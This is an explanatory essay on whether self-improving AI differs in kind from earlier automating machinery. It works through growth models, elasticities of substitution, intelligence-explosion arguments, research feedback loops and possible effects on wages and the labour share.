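# Is self-improving AI different in kind from earlier automating machinery?

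## What would make AI a different kind of machine in economic terms

Automation is the transfer of a task from human labour to machines or software. It has gone on for more than two centuries, first in spinning, weaving and farm work, later in telephone exchanges and offices, and now in tasks such as writing computer programs. Economists class both machines and software as capital, meaning things that are produced and then used to produce other things, as buildings and computer chips are. In these terms, all automation moves tasks from labour to capital. The dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) is whether its effects on growth, pay and living standards will resemble those of earlier machines or be fundamentally different.

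### From the flail to the coding agent

English farm labourers spent the winter threshing, which meant loosening grain from its husks by hand with a flail. Threshing provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income, according to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020), a study of the later riots over threshing machines. Andrew Meikle invented the first threshing machine in 1786, but early models were expensive and unreliable, and adoption picked up only after 1810, as prices fell. Horse-powered machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold. Winter unemployment was 7.6 per cent where the machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. Summer unemployment showed no link to the machines, which suggests that the loss of threshing work, rather than general poverty in those parishes, caused the winter gap.

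The new example has moved faster. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's production software as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. The figure covers only one firm, which also sells the tool, so it is no guide to software engineering at large. Engineers also do more than write code, and a machine may take over one task in a job and leave the others.

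Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the rule that most economic models now use: a firm automates a task once capital does it more cheaply per unit of output than labour. Suppose a labourer costs £100 a day and threshes 10 sacks, or £10 a sack, while a machine costs £300 a day and threshes 25, or £12 a sack. The firm keeps the labourer. It switches to a machine if a better one at the same price threshes more than 30 sacks a day, or if the labourer's daily wage rises above £120. Automation can therefore come from better machines or from higher wages, and both have happened over the past two centuries.

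### How inputs respond to one another

Much of the argument about AI depends on two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 per cent change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. If a farm takes on 1 per cent more workers and harvests 0.6 per cent more grain, the elasticity of its harvest with respect to labour is 0.6.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 5 per cent more machines per worker when the elasticity is 0.5, and about 21 per cent more when it is 2. Economists call the inputs complements when the elasticity is below one, since each is of limited use without the other, and substitutes when it is above one.

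The difference matters more when machines become very plentiful. The table starts with an economy that produces 100 units of output and pays half its income to workers and half to the owners of machines. It shows the result of multiplying the machines by 100 while the number and skill of the workers stay the same. The calculation uses the standard formula for such cases, in which output is proportional to (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is capital, L is labour and ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ for an elasticity of substitution σ. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(KL).) The labour share is the part of national income that goes to human work.

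| Elasticity of substitution | Output (100 before) | Labour share (50% before) | Wage, as a multiple of the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 198 | 99% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 3,025 | 9% | 5.5 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 5,050 | 1% | 1 |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between machines and labour, a hundredfold increase in machines raises output from 100 to just under 200. Adding more machines could never raise it past 200, because labour has become the scarce input. With an elasticity of 2, adding machines is enough to sustain growth, and labour's share of income becomes very small.

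Actual economies sit in the upper part of the table. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theoretical literature, take the present elasticity between capital and labour to be no higher than one. At that elasticity, adding machines is not enough to sustain growth. Technology that makes each hour of labour more productive has sustained it, advancing by about 2 per cent a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. Effective labour has therefore grown along with the stock of machines, which is why labour's share has not climbed towards 99 per cent, as it does in the first row.

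### Two regularities, and a test

Since the 1950s, growth theory has rested on two observations that economists call the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor. Over the long run, income per person in leading economies grows at a roughly constant rate, and labour's share of income stays roughly constant.

The evidence for steady growth is strong. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, which doubles income every 35 years and has multiplied it nearly twentyfold over the period. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones lists electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet, and observes that apparently none of them changed the long-run rate. Conversable Economist suggests that it may have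 taken all of these inventions just to keep growth at 2 per cent.

The labour share has held less steady, and calling it "roughly constant" now means allowing for a drift of several percentage points in a generation. In the United States it stayed around 63 per cent through the late twentieth century, then began a sustained decline in the early 2000s, with a sharp drop during the global financial crisis, according to Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), an analysis by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The latest official figure is 52.8 per cent, from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. AI did not start the decline, which began some twenty years before coding agents existed, although Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) presents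 the record low against the background of the AI boom. The New York Fed economists found that the fall since the pandemic followed the pattern of earlier business cycles and came, as before, from changes within industries. For the longer decline, economists have proposed technological change, the rise of "superstar" firms and higher mark-ups as causes.

With that allowance, a technology differs in kind from earlier machinery if it breaks these regularities, and only in degree if it continues them. Growth would break from its past pattern if its rate rose lastingly or, in the extreme case, became explosive, meaning that the percentage rate itself kept rising. The labour share would break from its pattern if it fell towards zero, well beyond the recent drift. In the models, the two breaks usually occur together, though Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which machines drive rapid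 growth and labour keeps its share.

The test is demanding. Even an invention that raised national output by a fifth over ten years would differ only in degree. Growth would run at nearly 4 per cent for the decade, which would be extraordinary, but would then return to 2 per cent, with everyone permanently richer. Machinery has passed the test once. World growth clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, and over the longer span of history the steady growth since then looks like the anomaly. By this standard, the machines of that period, taken together, did differ in kind from what came before.

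This test takes a long time to settle the question, because ten years of fast growth may only be a boom. In the meantime, the evidence has to be indirect. It consists of which conditions would produce a break in growth according to the models, and how close AI comes to meeting them.

### Making more machines and making better ones

Trammell and Korinek distinguish self-replication from self-improvement, which discussions of those conditions often conflate. Self-replication comes from automating production, and means that machines produce more machines without human labour, whether or not the new ones are better. Self-improvement comes from automating research and development, and yields better designs, whether or not anybody builds more machines. A workshop that kept making Meikle's 1786 thresher without staff would replicate without improving, while a program that redesigned the thresher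 every winter but left carpenters and smiths to build it would improve without replicating. The distinction matters because, in the models Trammell and Korinek review, full self-replication reliably breaks both regularities, while automated research alone may not.

Self-improving AI and earlier automating machinery are both feedback loops, in which what a system produces today helps it produce more tomorrow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of such a loop as an elasticity and shows why the dividing line is one. Its main example is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of AI capability takes half as much computing power to reach. The elasticity is then the percentage rise in the flow of further improvements for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency. If the elasticity is 0.5, a doubling of efficiency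 raises the flow by 41 per cent, which is less than a doubling, so progress in percentage terms slows by more than a quarter. If it is 1.5, the flow nearly triples and the percentage rate goes up. Acceleration is self-sustaining only in the second case, where progress speeds up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. By the same economists' rough estimate, AI research has not reached that point, because one more unit of model capability raises research productivity by about 9 per cent and acceleration would need 15.

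Cunningham and colleagues complain that writers use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history, and others only to one that has fully automated the process. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, finds that researchers use "self-improvement" for a model that revises its own answer, training on data the model generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research unaided. The shared term obscures how little these have in common economically, since a model that revises its own answer has not made its successor any better.

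Recursive self-improvement is best defined broadly, as AI contributing to the making of better AI, and called "full" when AI does this without human researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "full" in much this way, for systems that could build their own successors. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It describes weak loops with people in them as arguably already running, but says it remains unclear whether autonomous ones would take off or fizzle out. So AI does improve itself in the broad sense, but we can't infer from this how it will affect growth.

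### What "value for humans" can mean

People who ask whether AI will be economically good or bad for humans may have different measures in mind, and a machine can raise one while lowering another.

Economists measure what buyers gain from a good as consumer surplus, the difference between what the good is worth to them and what they pay. Someone who would pay up to £3 for a loaf and gets it for £1 has a surplus of £2. If cheaper threshing lowers the price to 80p, the surplus rises to £2.20, even though the baker receives less for the loaf. Spending and income figures can leave out gains like this.

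Earnings from human work are a separate question, and they too can be measured in more than one way. The labour share and the wage can move in opposite directions. In the table above, with an elasticity of 2, labour's share falls from 50 to 9 per cent while the wage rises five and a half times. Averages also hide the losses of particular workers. A labourer who lost a winter's threshing work in 1830 bought the same bread as everyone else but had less money to pay for it.

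The last way AI could differ in kind is if production no longer ended in human use, a possibility that earlier automation gave little reason to consider. A threshing machine is valuable only because it threshes grain that people eat. If machines came to build mostly other machines, output could grow very fast while little of it reached households. National accounts would still record this as growth because they count new machinery as output, so neither regularity would show the change.

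### Where opinion divides

One position is that AI differs from earlier machinery because it can do the research that leads to better AI, so that progress leads to further progress. Another is that the difference lies in flexibility, because machines able to do any kind of work, including physical work, could multiply without waiting for human labour. The opposing view is that AI is, in Jones and Tonetti's words, "the latest form of automation", and that the old pattern will persist or change only slowly because of weak links, the essential tasks that limit total output however abundant everything else becomes.

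## The view that self-improvement sets AI apart

The idea that AI differs in kind because it can improve itself dates from 1965, when I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

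If an AI system can do engineering, any improvement to it also improves the workforce that looks for the next improvement. A better loom makes cheaper cloth, and the profits may pay for another engineer, but engineers still have to design the next loom. The same goes for a welding robot, even one that welds parts for other robots. Jones, who stresses how steady US growth has been, concedes that there is a case that "this time is different", because automating intelligence arguably has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors had.

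### Reinvesting in the mind itself

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley turns Good's argument into a question about returns on investment. He points out that farming, science and computers all made later discoveries easier, but people could never use those gains to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better basic algorithms for thinking. An AI system could do the equivalent by acquiring more processors or rewriting its own code. On this view, the economic growth of the past few centuries came from a feedback loop in which the human brain stayed fixed, so that growth is a poor guide to a loop in which every component can improve.

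Whether a self-improving program qualifies depends on whether one improvement makes further ones possible, and how many. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a computer, and an optimising compiler can process its own code to make itself faster. A second run gains nothing, however, because the faster compiler applies the same optimisations as before. Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares this to buying a single bond and never reinvesting the interest.

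Yudkowsky illustrates the point with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in a rackets court at the University of Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in such a pile leads, on average, to k new neutrons. The reaction dies away if k is below one and grows if k is above one. The Chicago pile reached a k of only 1.0006, yet its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

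By analogy, an AI system's self-improvement would die out if its k were well below one, perhaps because each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power. With a k slightly above one, AI would gradually speed up the growth of the world economy. Good's explosion requires a k well above one. Yudkowsky argues for this last case partly from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If intelligence had become steeply harder to improve, the later step should have taken far longer. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it is also weak evidence about software, since natural selection and engineers find improvements in very different ways.

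### How economists wrote the idea down

Aghion, Jones and Jones brought Good's idea into growth theory in 2017, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. (One of the two Joneses is Charles Jones, who wrote *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.) They describe an AI system that works only on improving itself with a single equation, in which A is its level of ability:

Improvement per year = A^(1+ω)

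Ability grows at a constant percentage rate if ω is zero, and at a falling rate if ω is negative. If ω is positive, the rate rises so quickly that the formula gives infinite ability after 1/(ω × g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. With ω equal to 0.5, a system that starts out improving at 20 per cent a year would reach that point in ten years.

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosive growth. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite by a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. On a graph, it appears as a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve approaches but never crosses. Type II can be a useful model even if output never becomes infinite. An exponential curve describes the early spread of an epidemic well, although the number of people is finite. Similarly, a curve with a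 singularity might describe AI progress well for several years before some limit slowed it.

The equation makes Good's claim precise but doesn't support it, because whether the claim is true depends on the sign of ω. Any judgment about that sign requires knowing what makes research productive.

### The research equation, step by step

Economists usually start from an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how to apply it to AI. In its original form, it describes human researchers:

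New ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas they have to build on, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ is at most one, and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers produce 74 per cent more ideas, not 100 per cent more. The exponent β allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows what it does to the growth rate:

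Growth rate of ideas = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.5, each doubling of the stock of ideas cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent, unless more people go into research. With these values of λ and β, keeping growth steady takes 54 per cent more researchers for every doubling. Growth theory can therefore explain steady growth by the rising number of researchers, even though ideas are getting harder to find.

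Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that the ideas in question are ways of making AI software more efficient. A then stands for algorithmic efficiency. The number of AI researchers equals computing power, C, times algorithmic efficiency:

L = C × A

If a data centre can run 10,000 AI researchers and they find a way to double algorithmic efficiency, it can run 20,000 on the same chips. Putting C × A in place of L gives a new growth rate:

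Growth rate of efficiency = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With computing power held constant, only the last term can change. It rises with A if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth is explosive if the first effect is larger. This matches Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of an elasticity of one, because the elasticity here is 1 + λ − β. The missing ω equals λ − β.

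Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If λ − β is 0.3, each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the last (2^−0.3), so the second takes just under ten months and the third about eight. These times form a geometric series, so their total stays below 12/(1 − 2^−0.3), or about 64 months, however many doublings there are. If λ − β is −0.3, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last. The table gives the total time in months.

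| Doublings | Efficiency, as a multiple of the start | λ − β = 0.3 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 22 | 24 | 27 |
| 5 | 32 | 41 | 60 | 95 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 120 | 363 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 63 | 240 | 3,271 |

The three cases are only five months apart after two doublings, but after ten doublings the first has taken less than five years and the last about thirty. It would be hard to tell from the first two years alone which case was occurring, particularly since measurements of AI progress are noisy.

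The derivation also shows how AI differs from a loom in economic terms. When the number of researchers does not depend on the technology they are improving, the exponent on A in the growth rate is −β, which is negative, so progress slows down unless someone adds researchers. When the technology does the research, the exponent is λ − β, which can have either sign, so automating research removes a reason to expect a slowdown but doesn't guarantee acceleration.

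Ord notes that this is strictly a model of a "labour explosion", since the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. That makes it something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on increasing their own intelligence whenever that was more productive.

### Why "unquestionably" is too strong

Good's premise holds throughout the right-hand column of the table. Each AI system designs a better one, no human takes part, and the process never stops. There is still no explosion, because each improvement increases the difficulty of finding the next one more than it increases the ability to find it. Good's conclusion therefore requires more than the premise that a machine can design a better machine. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, identified the further premise as a "proportionality thesis", which says that a given increase in intelligence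 brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design.

The same column counts against a bolder claim. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a process good at improving other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or explode, and was very unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace. Perfectly steady growth would indeed be a coincidence, because it requires λ and β to be exactly equal. But a negative λ − β needn't mean flatlining. In the example, efficiency still rises at a human pace, increasing a thousandfold in thirty years.

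Aghion and colleagues ask whether β would be the same for machines as for people. Ideas may become harder to find partly because researchers have to learn more before they reach the frontier of their field. An AI system that could take in far more of what is already known might escape this burden. The other reason is that people find the easiest ideas first, which would apply to any researcher, human or AI. As Aghion and colleagues put it, AI may solve a problem with the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond". Estimates of β from human research may therefore overstate the difficulty for AI, though nobody knows by how much.

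### When output pays for research

The discussion so far has assumed that computing power is constant. In a real economy, better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computers, which can do more research. Aghion and colleagues show that this second loop can make growth explosive even if people still do part of the work.

Their condition takes the loop one stage at a time. Suppose that 1 per cent more ideas directly raises output by 1 per cent, and that machines do half of all production tasks. The extra output pays for more machines, which produce more output in turn, until the stock of machines has risen by 2 per cent. If machines also do half of research, this raises the yearly flow of ideas by 1 per cent. With β at 0.5, the stock of ideas can then rise by 2 per cent before the growing difficulty of research cancels the gain. One trip round the loop has turned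 1 per cent more ideas into 2 per cent more, and growth is explosive. If machines did only a fifth of research, the same trip would yield 0.8 per cent and growth would settle at a steady rate. (Charles Jones later marked one step in the published proof as wrong, and pointed readers to a correct proof by Philip Trammell and another by ChatGPT. The result stands.)

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of sectors. Automating research strengthens growth through two channels. In the technological channel, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, which in turn speeds up research in the first. Better software, for example, helps engineers design better chips. In the economic channel, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two channels together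 are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither is strong enough alone.

Progress can amplify itself across a network even if it would not do so in any single part. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds that this can happen among organisations that learn from one another. Suppose that each unit of gain at either of two laboratories leads to a further 0.8 units there and 0.3 units at the other. Either laboratory's gains would die away if it worked alone, but together each unit leads to 1.1 further units, so progress amplifies itself. A study of any one company could therefore miss explosive progress in the industry as a whole.

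In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article for general readers, Davidson and the same co-authors say that the condition for explosive growth depends on the labour share, on how steeply returns to research diminish in sectors such as AI algorithms and computer hardware, and on the share of each sector's tasks that AI does. They calculate that if AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 per cent would be enough for explosive growth. At 8 per cent, the economy's long-run growth rate would only double, so most of the effect comes shortly before the threshold. Returns have diminished much less in hardware research than elsewhere, and automating a task there contributes about ten times as much towards an explosion as automating a task in the production of final goods.

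Their best-known result comes from a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in every other sector, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. Crossing the threshold for a singularity doesn't by itself imply one so soon, since an economy only just past it might take many decades to reach one.

Both the 13 per cent and the six years rest on an elasticity of substitution of one between the tasks that AI does and those that people do. With a value below one, the tasks left to people become weak links, which is why Jones and Tonetti expect a much slower change. The six-year figure leaves such bottlenecks out altogether, as Davidson and colleagues state plainly. (Anton Korinek, one of the four, now heads a group of economists at the Anthropic Institute, but did this research at the University of Virginia.)

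A rough check also gives some reason to treat the 13 per cent threshold as a property of the model rather than a forecast. At an elasticity of one, labour's share of income falls in proportion to the share of its tasks that machines take over. The US labour share has fallen by about a sixth since the late twentieth century. If automation caused all of that fall, machines have taken over more than 13 per cent of labour's tasks, yet growth has not taken off. The comparison is loose, because higher mark-ups may explain some of the fall, and nothing suggests that machines took over research to the same extent.

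Weak links do not rule out explosive growth, though, if automation continues. Suppose 1,000 researchers are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, with ten on each. Once AI does 90 of the tasks, each of the other ten can have 100 researchers. Aghion and colleagues show that if AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, this concentration of effort permanently raises long-run growth, but to a steady rate rather than an explosive one. Davidson and colleagues find that sufficiently fast automation can keep growth explosive despite bottlenecks. How fast AI takes over the remaining tasks may therefore matter more than how many it already does.

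### How long one trip round the loop takes

In all these equations, an improvement speeds up research as soon as it exists. In practice, somebody has to build the improvement into a new system, then train, test and deploy that system, before the improvement can help. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

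If every trip takes at least a month, only a limited number fit in before any given date. Each adds a limited amount, so ability can become enormous but not infinite. A singularity requires infinitely many trips in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. Trips of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years, so they produce a singularity even if each adds only the same small gain. Trips of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total time grows without limit, so they can't produce a singularity however much each one adds.

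In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a self-improvement loop. In his scenario, computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on them take over the work of making them faster. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the whole series ends after four years. Ord regards this as instructive but impractical, because each generation of chips has taken more labour and capital than the last, and a new production process takes time to set up however fast its designers think.

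Generation times vary widely. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips takes decades, finding a better way of training models takes months, and writing a better scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools) takes seconds. The shortest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An AI system that kept rewriting its own scaffold while the model inside stayed the same would probably soon run out of improvements.

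In the worked example, with λ − β at 0.3, the eighth doubling of efficiency takes less than three months. If training and deploying a successor also takes three months, then from that doubling on, the equation has gains speeding up research before any working system contains them. A minimum generation time would therefore prevent the singularity at 64 months, but it would take effect only about four years in, after efficiency had already risen 128-fold.

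Yudkowsky's example of the Chicago nuclear pile shows how much the delay matters. About 0.6 per cent of the pile's neutrons came out late, from the further breakdown of fission products, and the reaction's pace depended on them because it could not sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons alone had produced the same k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Burtsev derives a similar limit for AI. If each development cycle multiplies a gain by 1.2 and lasts six months, the gain can grow by at most 44 per cent a year, however much money and computing power go into research. Burtsev adds that self-amplification may be temporary, since research can become hard enough to bring the multiple back below one.

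If an explosion happens, Ord expects growth to accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once that time can shrink no further, and then level off as the remaining improvements run out. This would still pass the test for a difference in kind if the economy followed the same path. A loop can also have large effects without accelerating. If AI made its own development ten times faster, ten years of progress at the human pace would take one year.

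Ord's result also weakens the case for settling the matter by measurement. An elasticity above one in the range researchers can observe is evidence for an explosion, and an elasticity below one is evidence against, but neither is proof, because what happens later depends on the elasticity beyond that range. Ord suggests watching how the elasticity changes over time, and proposes that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. Measurement is also difficult because, in Burtsev's model, a loop can pass the threshold well before progress visibly speeds up, while heavy spending can produce fast progress in a loop that is still below it.

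### From better software to more goods

Even if AI software improved explosively, national output might not grow explosively. Aghion and colleagues divide work into cognitive and physical tasks and suppose that AI's ability explodes only at the cognitive ones. If physical tasks are essential to production, as they surely are, unlimited intelligence may directly add little to output. As evidence, they note that calculation became more than a hundred billion times faster between a British codebreaking machine of 1943 and the fastest supercomputer of 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate. Power stations improved only modestly over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much more efficient they can become.

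Incentives could also slow innovation. Aghion and colleagues consider innovations that need a first step by AI and a second by human researchers. The faster AI completes the first step, the sooner a rival product displaces each new one, and the less a company earns from paying people to complete the second. In the extreme case, it earns nothing, human research stops, and innovation tapers off. This argument applies only while research is partly automated and still needs people, as it does at AI companies now.

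Very capable AI might get round the physical limit indirectly, by inventing better robots, materials and production methods that raise productivity at physical tasks. Acceleration may even be more likely when AI also improves physical technology. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop alone about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining accelerating progress, against about 65 per cent for a loop through chip technology and 80 per cent for one through chip production. These figures are judgements, but they fit Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automated research may not be enough by itself.

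## The view that flexibility sets AI apart

The other main argument for a difference in kind depends more on the range of work that machines can do than on research. Meikle's thresher could only thresh. A labourer who lost winter work to it could still dig ditches or move to a factory town, and somebody had to feed the machine. Economist Noah Smith's 2024 Noahpinion article *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* notes that power looms and steam shovels also replaced muscle but needed people to operate them. New occupations also kept appearing for displaced workers.

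A machine that could learn any task could learn the new occupations too. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a 2025 essay by Matthew Barnett, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can substitute for people in all work, including physical tasks and any new tasks that arise. Trammell and Korinek explain that new tasks would offer workers no lasting protection, because people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do any job a person can do.

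The worry is older than current AI. In a 1982 passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief wrote that machines had once displaced muscle but were now taking over "the functions of the human nervous system". He concluded that past experience was no longer a reliable guide. But the computers of the following decades took over only some mental tasks, and the argument requires a machine that can take over all of them.

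### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek show what such a machine would do to growth with a very simple equation:

Y = AK + BL

Y is yearly output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and B is what one worker produces in a year. Machines and workers are perfect substitutes because their outputs are added together, so production would continue with no workers. If output is counted in machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

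Suppose that A is 0.5, so that 100 machines produce the equivalent of 50 more in a year. People consume half of that output, and the other half becomes 25 new machines. Five old machines wear out, a depreciation rate of 5 per cent. The stock therefore grows by 20 per cent a year. With continuous compounding, it doubles about every three and a half years. Growth does not slow, because the new machines need no operators.

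Suppose also that workers and machines each produce half of output at the start, and that workers consume everything they produce. After five doublings, or about 17 years, labour's share of income has fallen to 3 per cent. Each worker still produces B, so the wage has not changed. Neither of the regularities Kaldor described still holds, since growth is far above 2 per cent and the labour share is falling towards zero.

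Growth is fast but steady while A is fixed, and becomes explosive if A rises. If A improved by 2 per cent a year, it would reach 1 after 35 years, and the stock of machines would then be growing by 45 per cent a year. Steady improvement in machines that can already do everything is enough to produce this, even if research does not speed up.

The switch may eventually happen even without that improvement. A robot that could do any job for £400,000 a year is no use to a firm that pays its workers £40,000 each. But if wages rise by 2 per cent a year and the robot's cost stays the same, the robot becomes the cheaper option after about 116 years. Trammell and Korinek infer that fast growth with a collapsing labour share will probably arrive at some point, if such machines can be built at all. They see little sign of it yet, even in the supply chains for robots and computers.

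### Does research have to be automated too?

The machines in this example break both regularities even if people still do all the research. Automating research alone makes growth explosive only if the effect of extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas (λ greater than β). Trammell and Korinek cite an economy-wide estimate that λ is about a third of β. At that ratio, with population growing by 1 per cent a year, automating research would raise long-run productivity growth only from a third of a per cent to half a per cent a year. Labour would probably keep a substantial share of income, because production would still depend on it.

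The ratio looks more favourable in the fields closest to AI. Trammell and Korinek put it at about five for semiconductors and above one for AI software, assuming these fields don't benefit from progress elsewhere. Automated research could also cause a burst of growth even if the long-run rate hardly changed. They calculate that, with software as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity has been doubling every ten months.

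Self-improvement is therefore not necessary for a break with the past, and may not be sufficient. It could still determine when that break happens, because a burst of automated research might lead sooner to machines that can do everything else.

Flexibility also matters more in some parts of the economy than in others. In a special case described by Trammell and Korinek, machines build more machines unaided but consumer goods still need people, and labour keeps its share of income. If the stock of machines grows by 20 per cent a year and machines earn a third of the income from consumer goods, consumption grows by nearly 7 per cent a year and workers keep the other two thirds. The result holds only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers in consumer goods is exactly one. But it shows that rapid growth depends on whether machines can build more machines unaided, while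 the labour share depends on whether they can also replace people in making consumer goods.

### From helping workers to replacing them

Machines are unlikely to become fully flexible all at once. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, models a gradual change in which computers first take the jobs where people have the smallest advantage over them. Every job makes the others more valuable, so a computer that does a firm's accounts raises the value of the people who sell its products. While computers do few jobs, wages rise with output. Once they do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices do. Wages could therefore collapse even after rising for two centuries.

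With what Hanson calls conservative assumptions, world output grows by 4.3 per cent a year before the change and by 45 per cent after it, doubling every 18 months. Wages halve every two years because Hanson assumes that computer prices do. The transition could be quick, and in one example computers go from doing 25 per cent of job types to doing 75 per cent in four years. If people keep some jobs that only humans can do, amounting to a 5 per cent share of production, output doubles every 27 months instead and wages rise with output.

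Most of the extra growth comes from the assumption about computer prices. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, show that quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. If prices fall by 8 per cent a year, Hanson's formula gives growth of about 14 per cent a year. Chips that do many calculations in parallel, including AI chips, have kept improving for longer, so the truth may lie between the two, but even the lower figure would be a clear break from past growth.

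### When wages rise, stall or fall

If output soars while labour's share of it collapses, wages could rise or fall. In an essay on full automation, Trammell discusses the common intuition that nobody will pay a person a decent wage if a robot can do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. This holds for a single trade, because a flood of cheap workers lowers the price of what that trade sells, but not necessarily for a whole economy. Robots that can do everything resemble a larger population, and an economy with twice as many people, buildings and tools would pay roughly the same wages as before. Instead of wages falling, the kilowatt-hour would become more valuable.

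In the simplest case, wages stagnate. They rise if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, because even slight complementarity has a large effect once machines are very plentiful. They can also rise if technology keeps making workers more productive.

Wages can fall if robots draw investment away from the equipment workers use. Suppose firms can produce goods either with robots alone or with people using equipment such as tools and vehicles. Investors divide their money so that the last pound earns the same return in both. When robots become more productive, investors move money from equipment to robots until the remaining equipment is scarce enough to earn the higher return. If equipment earns a third of the income from production with people, a fourfold rise in robot productivity cuts equipment per worker to an eighth and halves the wage. To prevent any fall, the technology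 that helps workers would have to improve at least half as fast, in percentage terms, as the robots do. Wages therefore depend on which technologies research improves, as well as how fast it improves them.

Some workers can lose even when the average wage rises. In the most extreme of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32 per cent higher by 2030. Compared with a world without AI, pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 per cent lower, while pay in all other occupations grows faster. AI that is flexible only in cognitive work would thus benefit many manual workers, but they would lose that advantage if a machine could do both kinds of work.

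### The limit set by land and energy

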